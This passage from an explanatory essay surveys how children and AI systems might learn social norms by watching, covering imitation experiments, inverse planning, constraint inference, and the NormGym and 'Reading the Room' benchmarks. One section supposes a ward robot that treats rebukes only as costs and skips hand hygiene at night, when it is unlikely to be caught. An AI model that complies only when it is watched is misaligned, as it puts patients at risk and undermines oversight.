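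Another rival explanation, from Markus Paulus and colleagues, is that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who leans forward usually steadies herself with her hands on the table, and the adult did the same only when her hands were free. Beisert and colleagues reply that this can't explain their new result, because the adult's hands were under the blanket and most infants still copied her.

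Later studies have made every explanation harder to accept. *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction* (Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues, 2017) tracked the eyes of 34 infants and found no difference between conditions in how long they looked at the head-touch. This counts against distraction, but copying didn't differ between conditions either, so the study can't show what causes that difference when it does occur. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) also found almost identical rates of copying, in 63 infants. The adult in this study did not shiver or say that she was cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious.

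Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013), in *Beyond rational imitation*, replicated the original difference in a study of 69 infants, but only when the adult spoke to and looked at them. When she performed the same actions without addressing them, whether her hands were free had no reliable effect on their imitation.

| Study | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
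| Beisert and colleagues, original method | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | Not tested | 11 of 15 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

Two of the original researchers, Király and Gergely, now reject the 2002 explanation as it stood. They point out that it counted both copying and not copying as signs of rational inference, so no result could have refuted it. Király and colleagues also noticed that the infants copied loosely. Of the 28 who imitated the head-touch in the team's first experiment, only three used their foreheads on the first attempt. The rest used their mouths, noses or cheeks, or just brought their heads close to the lamp. The infants seem to have learned to touch the lamp with their heads rather than to make a particular movement.

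### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy parts of a demonstration even when they can see that those parts are useless, which psychologists call over-imitation. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil showed preschool children an adult who took toys out of puzzle boxes, adding steps that did nothing. The researchers had already trained the children to spot unnecessary steps, and in one experiment told them to leave out anything silly or extra, but the children still copied the useless steps. Lyons and colleagues concluded that over-imitation is a mistake about causes, in which children automatically take an adult's deliberate action on an object to be part of how the object works.

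This explanation has some support. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) cites evidence that children copy a useless step less when the adult uses one tool for it and a different tool for the step that works. Using the same tool for both steps may make the useless one look functional.

Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson (2011) argued instead that children learn a norm. They asked five-year-olds which steps were needed to reach the goal. Most did not name the useless step, although most named a comparable step that was necessary. Most could also say what the necessary step was for but were unsure about the useless one. The children may still have thought the useless step had a purpose they hadn't worked out. But in a later study that Király and colleagues cite, Kenward found that preschoolers copied steps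 they had already discovered to be unnecessary, apparently because they saw them as norms.

A mistaken belief that unnecessary actions are needed also does not explain well why older children copy them. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects whose workings were easy to understand, yet 62% of children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more. Children who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than children who left it out did.

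In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), Stefanie Keupp and colleagues also found that preschoolers copied a useless step less when its material cost was high. This is hard to explain if copying is automatic, or if children believe the step is necessary and still want the result. But it doesn't prove that they see the step as a norm, since a child who copied to please the adult could also decide that the step wasn't worth it. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues find no such selectivity in language models. They treat the norm explanation as established for children, which goes slightly beyond this evidence.

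Children may copy for more than one reason. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), an adult demonstrated an inefficient way to get a marble out of a box, told the child to do it however they liked, and left the room. Children copied kind and unkind adults equally. Once another adult had shown them an efficient method, they preferred the kind adult's way. This suggests that children copy by default when they know only one method, and that social preferences affect which method they choose once they know two.

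### Seeing a rule in a single act

Children's objections to other people's behaviour give better evidence about norms than their copying does, because a child who copies may only be playing safe. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then joined in and broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Both age groups protested or corrected the puppet more when the movement was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. They were judging what the movement counted as in the game. According to the objection, a learner can't make that kind of judgement from the movement alone. But an adult had taught them the game, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have learned its rules by watching.

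In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues had three-year-olds watch an adult perform an action once. The adult did not teach the action or suggest, through words or behaviour, that it followed a rule. The children still objected when someone else then did it differently. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists" and describe them as moving from "is" to "ought", a step that Hume said needs a further premise.

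The children added that premise themselves, and here it was false because there was no rule. A three-year-old who saw one nurse press the lever with her elbow might tell off the next nurse for using her hand. The assumption is still useful in everyday life, where much of what adults do deliberately in front of children follows some convention. It leads children to look for norms, but doesn't help them check whether a norm they infer is real.

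### Inverse planning and natural pedagogy

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people get from an action to its purpose. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that an observer imagines how someone with each possible goal would act, then works backwards from what the person did:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}, \text{situation}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}, \text{situation}) \, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{situation})$$

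The first term on the right is a noisy planner like those in inverse reinforcement learning. The second is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that using the elbow matters to the nurse and a 90% chance that she only wants gel. A nurse who cares about using her elbow does so 90% of the time. One who only wants gel uses it 1% of the time when her hands are free and 90% of the time when she is carrying a tray. If she uses her elbow with free hands, the probability that it matters becomes

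$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.91.$$

If she is carrying a tray, replacing 0.01 with 0.9 leaves the probability at 10%. Infants in the 2002 lamp experiment showed this pattern.

Baker and colleagues tested their model on adults, who watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of several marked places it was heading for. The model's predictions closely matched the adults' judgements, especially when it allowed for the figure changing its goal on the way. But the adults could see the possible goals on the screen, while a toddler watching an unfamiliar action doesn't have the possible goals marked out.

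According to natural pedagogy, a theory by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, children expect to learn something new and relevant when an adult makes eye contact or talks to them in the way people talk to children. Király and colleagues combine this with the assumption that people act efficiently. On their account, an infant who sees an adult touch a lamp with her head first learns that the lamp lights up and that touching it makes this happen. If the adult had no free hand, that is enough to explain why she used her head. If her hands were free, the infant concludes that people are supposed to touch the lamp with their heads.

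Two further results fit this account. When the adult stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it didn't light up, infants copied her much less, even though she had addressed them in the same way. When the lamp did light up, infants tested a week later copied her about as often when she was away as when she was there, so they weren't just trying to please her.

But children also copy actions that adults aren't deliberately showing them. Based on the published counts, about 13 of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored also used their heads. In Whiten, Allan and colleagues' *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), someone posing as a visitor to Edinburgh Zoo got a reward out of a puzzle box, adding unnecessary steps. Nobody told the people watching to copy the stranger, or even that they were in an experiment, but most of the children and most of the adults reproduced every unnecessary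 step.

Inverse planning and natural pedagogy are mostly complementary. In inverse planning, an observer can tell that an unnecessary tap on a box needs explaining, because someone who only wanted the toy would be unlikely to tap. The tap might be part of the mechanism, a personal habit or the proper way to open the box, and the observer chooses between these explanations according to how likely each already seemed. According to natural pedagogy, an adult's attention makes "the proper way" seem more likely. People at the zoo must have got that expectation from somewhere else, or copied for another reason.

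### Are children a counterexample?

Children learn from demonstrations without knowing the practice in advance. The toddlers in Meltzoff's study knew nothing about his dumbbell, and the three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' study had not been told any rules. If the objection means that a learner must already understand hand hygiene before learning anything about it by watching, children are good evidence against the objection.

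Children's success is much weaker evidence that observation alone is enough. Every explanation of it relies on expectations that the demonstration doesn't contain, such as that people act efficiently, that objects have uses, or that a deliberate action shows how things should be done. These expectations are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, or something close to them, and they are very general, like Davidson's principle of charity.

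Many of the experiments also gave children social cues that the robot at the door would not get. Meltzoff's experimenter called children by name and told them when it was their turn, and in most of the lamp studies the adult tried to get the infant's attention. The situation at the zoo is closer to the robot's, but the people there copied a stranger's steps, which doesn't show that they knew what the steps were for.

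### Where do the expectations come from?

By about their first birthday, infants seem to interpret actions in terms of goals and obstacles. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely calls this the "teleological stance" and argues that an infant can work out the most sensible route to a goal without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

Experience probably shapes these expectations. *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes growing evidence that infants get better at anticipating other people's actions as they learn to reach for things. Infants also learn more when the goal is obvious. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes a study of 70 infants. Some 16-month-olds saw an adult use a rake to fetch a toy car. Others first saw her stretch towards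 the car and heard her say, "I can't get it." According to the editorial, infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult had first shown what she wanted.

Some of these abilities appear gradually. Huang and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello in which 18-month-olds often completed acts they had only seen fail, while 12-month-olds seldom did. This change could come from learning, maturation or better hand control.

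Evidence from younger infants doesn't settle how much of this ability is innate. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns and found that, on average, newborns do imitate. But the results varied widely between studies, and none of the 13 differences in method it examined explained why. Even if newborns reliably stick out their tongues when an adult does, that doesn't show they understand what an action is for. The evidence for early social judgement has also weakened. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, found no evidence that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in its way.

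If children learn their expectations, thousands of earlier demonstrations could supply the information that a single one lacks. Children would still need some inductive bias to learn from those. By 18 months, a child has also had more than observation to learn from, because adults have spent those months talking to her, guiding her hands and stopping her when she does something wrong.

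## Can an agent learn a community's norms by watching it?

A robot on the ward sees dozens of nurses at work, not just single demonstrations. It also sees which shortcuts they all avoid and what happens when someone makes a mistake. An engineer could give it one general assumption, that the people here share some rules, and let it work out what those rules are.

### Shortcuts nobody takes

If someone passes up a route that would have paid, something may forbid it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. The observer already knows the demonstrator's reward and looks for missing constraints, which are states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid. When actions have predictable effects, the chance of a route $\xi$ that the constraints $C$ allow is

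$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward. A forbidden route has probability 0. Each new constraint removes terms from the sum and makes the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint therefore removes the most tempting routes without removing any that the demonstrator took.

Suppose a nurse loses one point for every step on the way to her patient. Walking straight in takes two steps, stopping at the gel dispenser takes four, and detouring to a sink takes seven. Without constraints, the model gives her an 88% chance of walking straight in and a 12% chance of using the dispenser. If every recording shows her using the dispenser, forbidding entry with unclean hands raises the probability of each recording from 12% to 95%. Forbidding the sink as well would raise it to 100%.

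Taken to its limit, the method forbids everything the demonstrators didn't happen to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. At their preferred threshold, the method would not add a constraint on the sink. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between making the demonstrations probable and keeping the set of constraints small.

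Scobee and Sastry tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It correctly identified the obstacle in the middle of the room, but also marked as forbidden three squares that weren't part of it. An obstacle isn't a norm, but their definition of a constraint covers both. It includes anything "infeasible or prohibited", such as the limits of a car's engine and the speed limit. To tell a wall from a rule, the robot would have to see someone try to cross it, because only a wall would physically stop them. Breaking a rule might instead bring a reaction from other people.

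The method also requires every demonstration to satisfy the constraint. If one recorded nurse enters with unclean hands, the method can no longer infer that doing so is forbidden.

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of constraints with a neural network, which can handle continuous movements. In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. A learner that trains in a simulator without the lion can still infer that it should avoid the shorter bridge, though not why. They found that learned constraints can transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards, which would suit a robot with one gripper. However, their constraints depend only on the current state and action, not on what the nurse touched earlier.

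Inferring norms this way relies on knowing the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume that the learner can observe the reward. A nurse who wants clean hands will stop at the dispenser even on a ward with no rule requiring it. A robot that has been told she cares only about speed will wrongly infer that there is such a rule.

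### Norms as shared hypotheses

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) allows for people who sometimes break the rules. It defines a norm as a function that classifies any history of behaviour as complying or violating. The learner starts with a list of candidate norms and a low degree of belief in each. It assumes that everyone else pursues their own interests while following the same norms. After each action it observes, the learner updates its beliefs as in inverse planning, but infers norms instead of goals.

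One experiment tested this in a simulated world where agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps to work out which of 68 candidate norms they followed. By the end it had learned 83% of the real norms on average, counting only those it was at least 95% sure of. Earlier methods that adjust behaviour by trial and error needed millions of steps.

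However, only 32% of the norms the newcomer believed in were real. It sometimes concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody ever broke this imaginary rule. The newcomer also tended to miss a real norm that required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. A ward robot could make both mistakes. Nurses might never enter a room during a fire alarm test only because the tests happen at lunchtime, and the robot could mistake this for a rule. It could also miss a real rule to rub in gel for 20 seconds if everyone is in too much of a hurry to follow it.

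In another experiment, three learners started without any norms and watched one another. Each tried out possible norms and took the others' tentative compliance as evidence that those norms existed, until they agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Learners that assume others share norms can therefore create norms where none existed, so several robots on one ward might teach one another rules that no nurse follows.

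### How much does a rebuke add?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments. A small calculation shows what sanctions could contribute. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the ward has a rule about cleaning hands before entering. It expects nurses to clean their hands on 90% of entries if there is a rule, and on 75% if there isn't, because many would do so anyway. A colleague stops 30% of nurses who enter with unclean hands if there is a rule, and 1%, for some unrelated reason, if there isn't.

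Each observation multiplies the odds of the rule by how much more probable it is with the rule than without it. For a nurse who cleans her hands, that is $0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2$. For one who doesn't and gets a rebuke, it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.25 \times 0.01} = 12.$$

| What the robot sees | Odds multiplied by | Belief in the rule, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse cleans her hands | 1.2 | 12% |
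| Ten nurses clean their hands | 6.2 | 41% |
| One nurse doesn't, and nobody reacts | 0.28 | 3% |
| One nurse doesn't, and a colleague stops her | 12 | 57% |

In this example, one rebuke is as strong evidence for a rule as between 13 and 14 compliant entries. The ratio depends on how often nurses would use the gel without a rule. If only 10% would, each compliant entry would multiply the odds of a rule by 9. A rebuke would multiply them by only about 3.3, because a nurse entering with unclean hands would then be strong evidence against a rule. Compliance is strong evidence when it is inconvenient, and an avoided shortcut is informative for the same reason.

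But a rebuke doesn't show which rule was broken. If the nurse was also wearing gloves and running late, the rebuke supports a rule against each of these things. The robot can narrow the possibilities by watching others. If colleagues who wear gloves aren't rebuked, the gloves are probably not the problem. So an efficient learner would use rebukes to find out that a rule exists and ordinary compliance to work out what the rule is.

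### Why test with silly rules?

A language model that cleans its gripper on a simulated ward may have learned about hand hygiene in training. To test whether it can learn a norm from a community, researchers need norms that it can't have learned in training. They use what Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "silly rules", which a community enforces although they make no material difference to anyone. Real societies have many, including dress codes, greeting rituals and lists of impolite words.

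The learner also can't work out a silly rule from its purpose, because it has none. The only evidence is what people do and how they react, so success is hard to explain unless the learner learned from the community. But such tests provide little evidence about how well it would learn norms that do have a purpose. A learner might do better on a real ward, where the danger of germs makes some rules more plausible than others. It might also learn every silly rule perfectly and still not understand why it should go to the sink when the dispenser is empty.

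### NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café has one hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, or queue in a zigzag. Other norms depend on the colour of an agent's shirt. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on the offender for one step.

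The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at least one other agent keeps breaking it. The newcomer records its best guess at the norm at each step and uses the last guess in a series of tests, half of them in places it hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer achieves "joint success" if it completes its errand without breaking the norm.

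| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled its score when it was given the norm, so most of its difficulty was in finding the norm rather than following it. The small drop in new places suggests that the strongest models had learned something more general than a safe path through the café. The human figure comes from 50 people who each tried two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best of those attempts. It shows that people can solve the tasks, but it isn't an average and shouldn't be compared directly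 with the models' scores. The tests cover only models released by September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the violations continued. They improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Every violation in NormGym draws a red cross, so one move that broke this supposed rule without drawing a cross should have been enough to refute it. Other agents made 173 such moves over 56 steps, but the model dropped the rule only when it received a cross itself.

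The test's design may have contributed to this weakness. According to the appendix, the prompt states in words when the model has received a cross, and the model's memory keeps up to five of its older violations. Other agents' crosses appear only in the current picture. The memory lists where the others moved in the last ten steps, but not whether anyone penalised them. Rerunning the test with a full log of everyone's crosses would show how much of the weakness is due to the models.

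Like the newcomer among the apple growers, the models inferred too many rules. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol break each final guess into separate rules and classify them. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's guesses, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only restated the task. For one queueing norm, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added an exit route and some no-go areas.

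Training helped a little, but it improved the model's judgement of single moves much more than its ability to investigate a norm for itself. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when taught both to choose permissible actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its accuracy at judging whether a move broke an unfamiliar norm rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, but joint success in the full test rose only from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Other agents' behaviour still hardly affected its guesses. A larger model might gain more.

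### "Reading the Room"

Wynn and colleagues test norms of speech instead of movement. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, discusses difficult exam questions with two agents that already know the community's norm. There are 48 possible norms, such as including a star symbol, starting with the invented word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." Their reasoning improves the newcomer's answers, so it has a reason to learn the norm. It mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 questions go on.

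A newcomer that only kept a record of past discussions rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** makes the message consistent with sample conversations, without stating a rule.
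- **Infer + Edit** states a rule based on such conversations and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages from the established agents with messages that met a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** also estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be.

Direct Edit followed the norm most reliably, in 61% of cases on average. The choice of model mattered as much as the design. Modules running on Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while those running on Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%. Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was much easier than using a word an exact number of times, though models may have trouble counting words even when they know the rule. Even when two rules had the same form, results could differ. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm.

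The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that had no effect on whether anyone answered. The newcomer copied these too, and the setups that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this, but the rule it produced also included a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. The modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less.

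A further test limited messages to 200 words, so copying a habit such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet left less room for the rest of the message. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following dropped in nearly every setup, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, unlike preschoolers, who copy a useless step less when it puts them at a disadvantage. The falling scores are indirect evidence for this, but they fit the earlier pattern, since the setups that had copied most also had the largest drops.

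### Can models tell a norm from a habit?

NormGym includes a similar test with a more encouraging result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. No agent received a cross for lacking the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms.

It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade a particular door. According to the main text, the model never mistook the habit for the norm. But according to the appendix, in one of these two cases the model inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses, and missed the rule about the door.

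The two studies are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than any that ran the modules in "Reading the Room", and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered. A red cross on the offender is also a clearer signal than "No response." NormGym's test was harder in one respect, because every other agent shared the habit, whereas in "Reading the Room" the habits belonged to individuals and a careful learner could have discarded anything that only one agent did. Running the same models through both tests would show whether stronger models are more selective.

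The instructions also explain some of the copying in "Reading the Room". The Direct Edit module is never shown a refusal and is instructed to match the patterns in the conversations, which include personal habits. It followed the norm more often than the modules that looked for one, but it had no way to tell the norm from the habits. This is close to what the objection to learning from observation predicts, which is that a learner that relies on resemblance can often behave correctly but can't tell which parts of its behaviour make it correct.

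### Does a sanction count as observation?

A robot that learns from a rebuke at the door is still learning from observation. A camera with a microphone can record the rebuke, which is part of life on the ward and isn't added for the robot's benefit. A critic could object that the rebuke works like a label, because it marks the act as wrong, and that learning from labels isn't learning from observation alone. But the robot still has to work out that it is a rebuke and what it is for. Excluding it would also exclude the part of the scene where the norm is easiest to see.

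A rebuke to the robot itself is different because it corrects the robot's own attempt. The robot has to act to get one, which on a ward could mean touching a patient with a dirty gripper. The models in NormGym learned mostly from their own violations, so a score of 55.3% doesn't measure what they could have learned by watching. They made the least use of the evidence that a pure observer would have to rely on. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner shows that watching can be enough to learn most of a set of norms, at least when the designers supply a list that contains the right ones.

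The models in both studies also had help in recognising sanctions. NormGym's prompt says that a red cross means an agent "violated the social norm". In "Reading the Room", the Contrastive module's instructions define a norm as something that leads to exclusion if an agent doesn't follow it. The newcomer that only kept a record received no such explanation. Its instructions told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, which could have implied that they were just shy. It may therefore have failed because it didn't know what a refusal meant, as well as because memory alone is insufficient.

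### A sign of wrongness or a cost?

A robot could instead treat a rebuke as something unpleasant to avoid, like a low battery. If enforcement is reliable, this can be enough to make the robot comply. Li and colleagues set the penalty for a violation at 20 points and the reward for each of the two goals at 10, so an agent never gains by breaking the norm.

They also trained simple reinforcement learning agents from scratch with these rewards. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the agents nearly always completed their errands but rarely followed the norm. With penalties, they completed only 11% to 16% of their goals and waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait. An agent can avoid penalties by standing still. But a better learner with the same rewards would have found the permitted route, so the experiment doesn't show that treating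 sanctions as negative rewards was the mistake.

The difference matters more when enforcement is inconsistent. Suppose that skipping the gel saves the robot 1 point and a rebuke loses it 20. By day the chance of a rebuke is 30%, so skipping loses it 6 points on average and the robot cleans its gripper. At night the chance is 1% and the average loss is 0.2 points, so the robot, which has learned when people get caught, skips the gel. A robot that treated the daytime rebukes as evidence of a rule would have a reason to clean its gripper at night too, if following the rule was also one of its goals.

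A robot that acts to avoid penalties also has no direct reason to respond when a colleague rebukes someone else, because the rebuke doesn't penalize the robot. To learn from it, the robot has to assume that the same standard applies to itself and the person rebuked.

A learner needs some prior assumptions to interpret a sanction, but not a full concept of wrongness. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, a norm is only a hidden yes-or-no rule that applies to everyone and affects what they do. They suggest that the same model could treat sanctions both as evidence that a norm exists and, separately, as a motive to comply with it. A program can use the evidence without feeling guilt or understanding blame. It might even learn that sanctions are evidence of norms, if it watched many communities and noticed that people tend to stop doing whatever draws a rebuke. It would still need an inductive bias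 to look for shared rules behind the rebukes, and its designers would have to supply a reason to obey those rules.

Even then, the robot would be learning what people enforce, and people sometimes enforce the wrong thing. A senior nurse who believes in the In/Out method might rebuke a colleague for walking in with unclean hands, even though the colleague was about to clean them at the bedside, as the WHO's five moments require. More rebukes of this kind would help the robot discover that the ward follows the In/Out method, but not whether that method protects the patient from the germs on the curtain.

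## What do instructions, corrections and deliberate teaching add?

Suppose the nurse finds out that the robot is watching, and she wants it to learn. She could empty the dispenser, press the lever, look at her dry hands and walk to the sink. This takes longer than cleaning her hands normally, but it shows the robot that pressing the lever isn't enough. She could also explain what the gel is for, answer the robot's questions, or grab its arm when it makes a mistake. With any of these methods, the robot would no longer be learning from observation alone, so they show what ordinary recordings lack and what it takes to supply it.

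### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both players receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these as it watches her. The rules don't reward teaching or learning directly, but both players score more when the robot knows what she wants.

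In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that sees a person make coffee every morning should aim for her to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The method also drops the usual assumption that she acts as efficiently as she would alone. An efficient demonstration teaches the robot poorly, because it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate.

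In one example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this would conclude only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

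Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator also visited other rewarding places. A standard maximum-entropy learner inferred the rewards more accurately from the instructive demonstrations. However, the best pair of strategies in such a game depends on the players being able to agree on them beforehand, which the researchers call infeasible in reality.

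### Showing and doing

People act differently when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to cross grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half only had to reach the goal. The other half were also told that someone would watch them and then use what they learned from watching on a different grid. This second group visited a greater variety of safe tiles and often walked back over them. They made 1.38 return visits on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group, yet earned about as many points.

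The researchers' model of a teacher chooses a demonstration $j$ according to how strongly it would lead an observer to the true reward $R$:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a more careful choice. For example, someone teaching the idea of an even number could give 2 three times, or give 2, 18 and 202. Both lists are correct, but only the second rules out "the number 2".

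A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were trying to teach, even though it wasn't told that anyone was teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) then tested human observers on demonstrations from this task. Observers' odds of judging a tile correctly were about 1.5 times higher when the demonstrator had been trying to teach. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from the demonstrations themselves.

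A deliberate demonstration can rule out explanations that an ordinary one leaves open, but only if the teacher knows which explanations the learner is considering. The people in this experiment had already played all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, so they knew what an observer might confuse. A nurse who has never thought about how the In/Out rule differs from the WHO's five moments has no reason to demonstrate that difference.

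### Mistaking a performance for a lesson

A robot that knows it is being taught can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game and found that the human teaches, the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, and she is better off as a result. Similarly, according to the theory of natural pedagogy, children expect to be taught when an adult addresses them. But the robot may be wrong about whether the human is teaching.

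Suppose the robot knows that gel is acceptable and thinks there is a 50% chance that washing at the sink is too. If both are acceptable, a nurse who is simply working uses each half the time. A nurse who is teaching always uses the sink, because the robot already knows about the gel. The robot sees her use the gel. If it assumes that she is simply working, the probability that the sink is acceptable falls to

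$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If the robot assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero. If she was just working, the robot has ruled out the sink for no good reason and won't go there when the gel runs out.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a similar example about walking on grass or pavement. They call people who simply pursue their goal literal and people who teach pedagogic, and they name each robot after the kind of person it expects. They prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result. The proof assumes that the result also gets no worse if the human instead starts teaching the literal robot.

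Real teachers can violate that assumption, so Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. The literal robot inferred rewards slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though this difference could be due to chance. Differences in how people teach may contribute to this result but aren't enough to explain it. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were not. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%.

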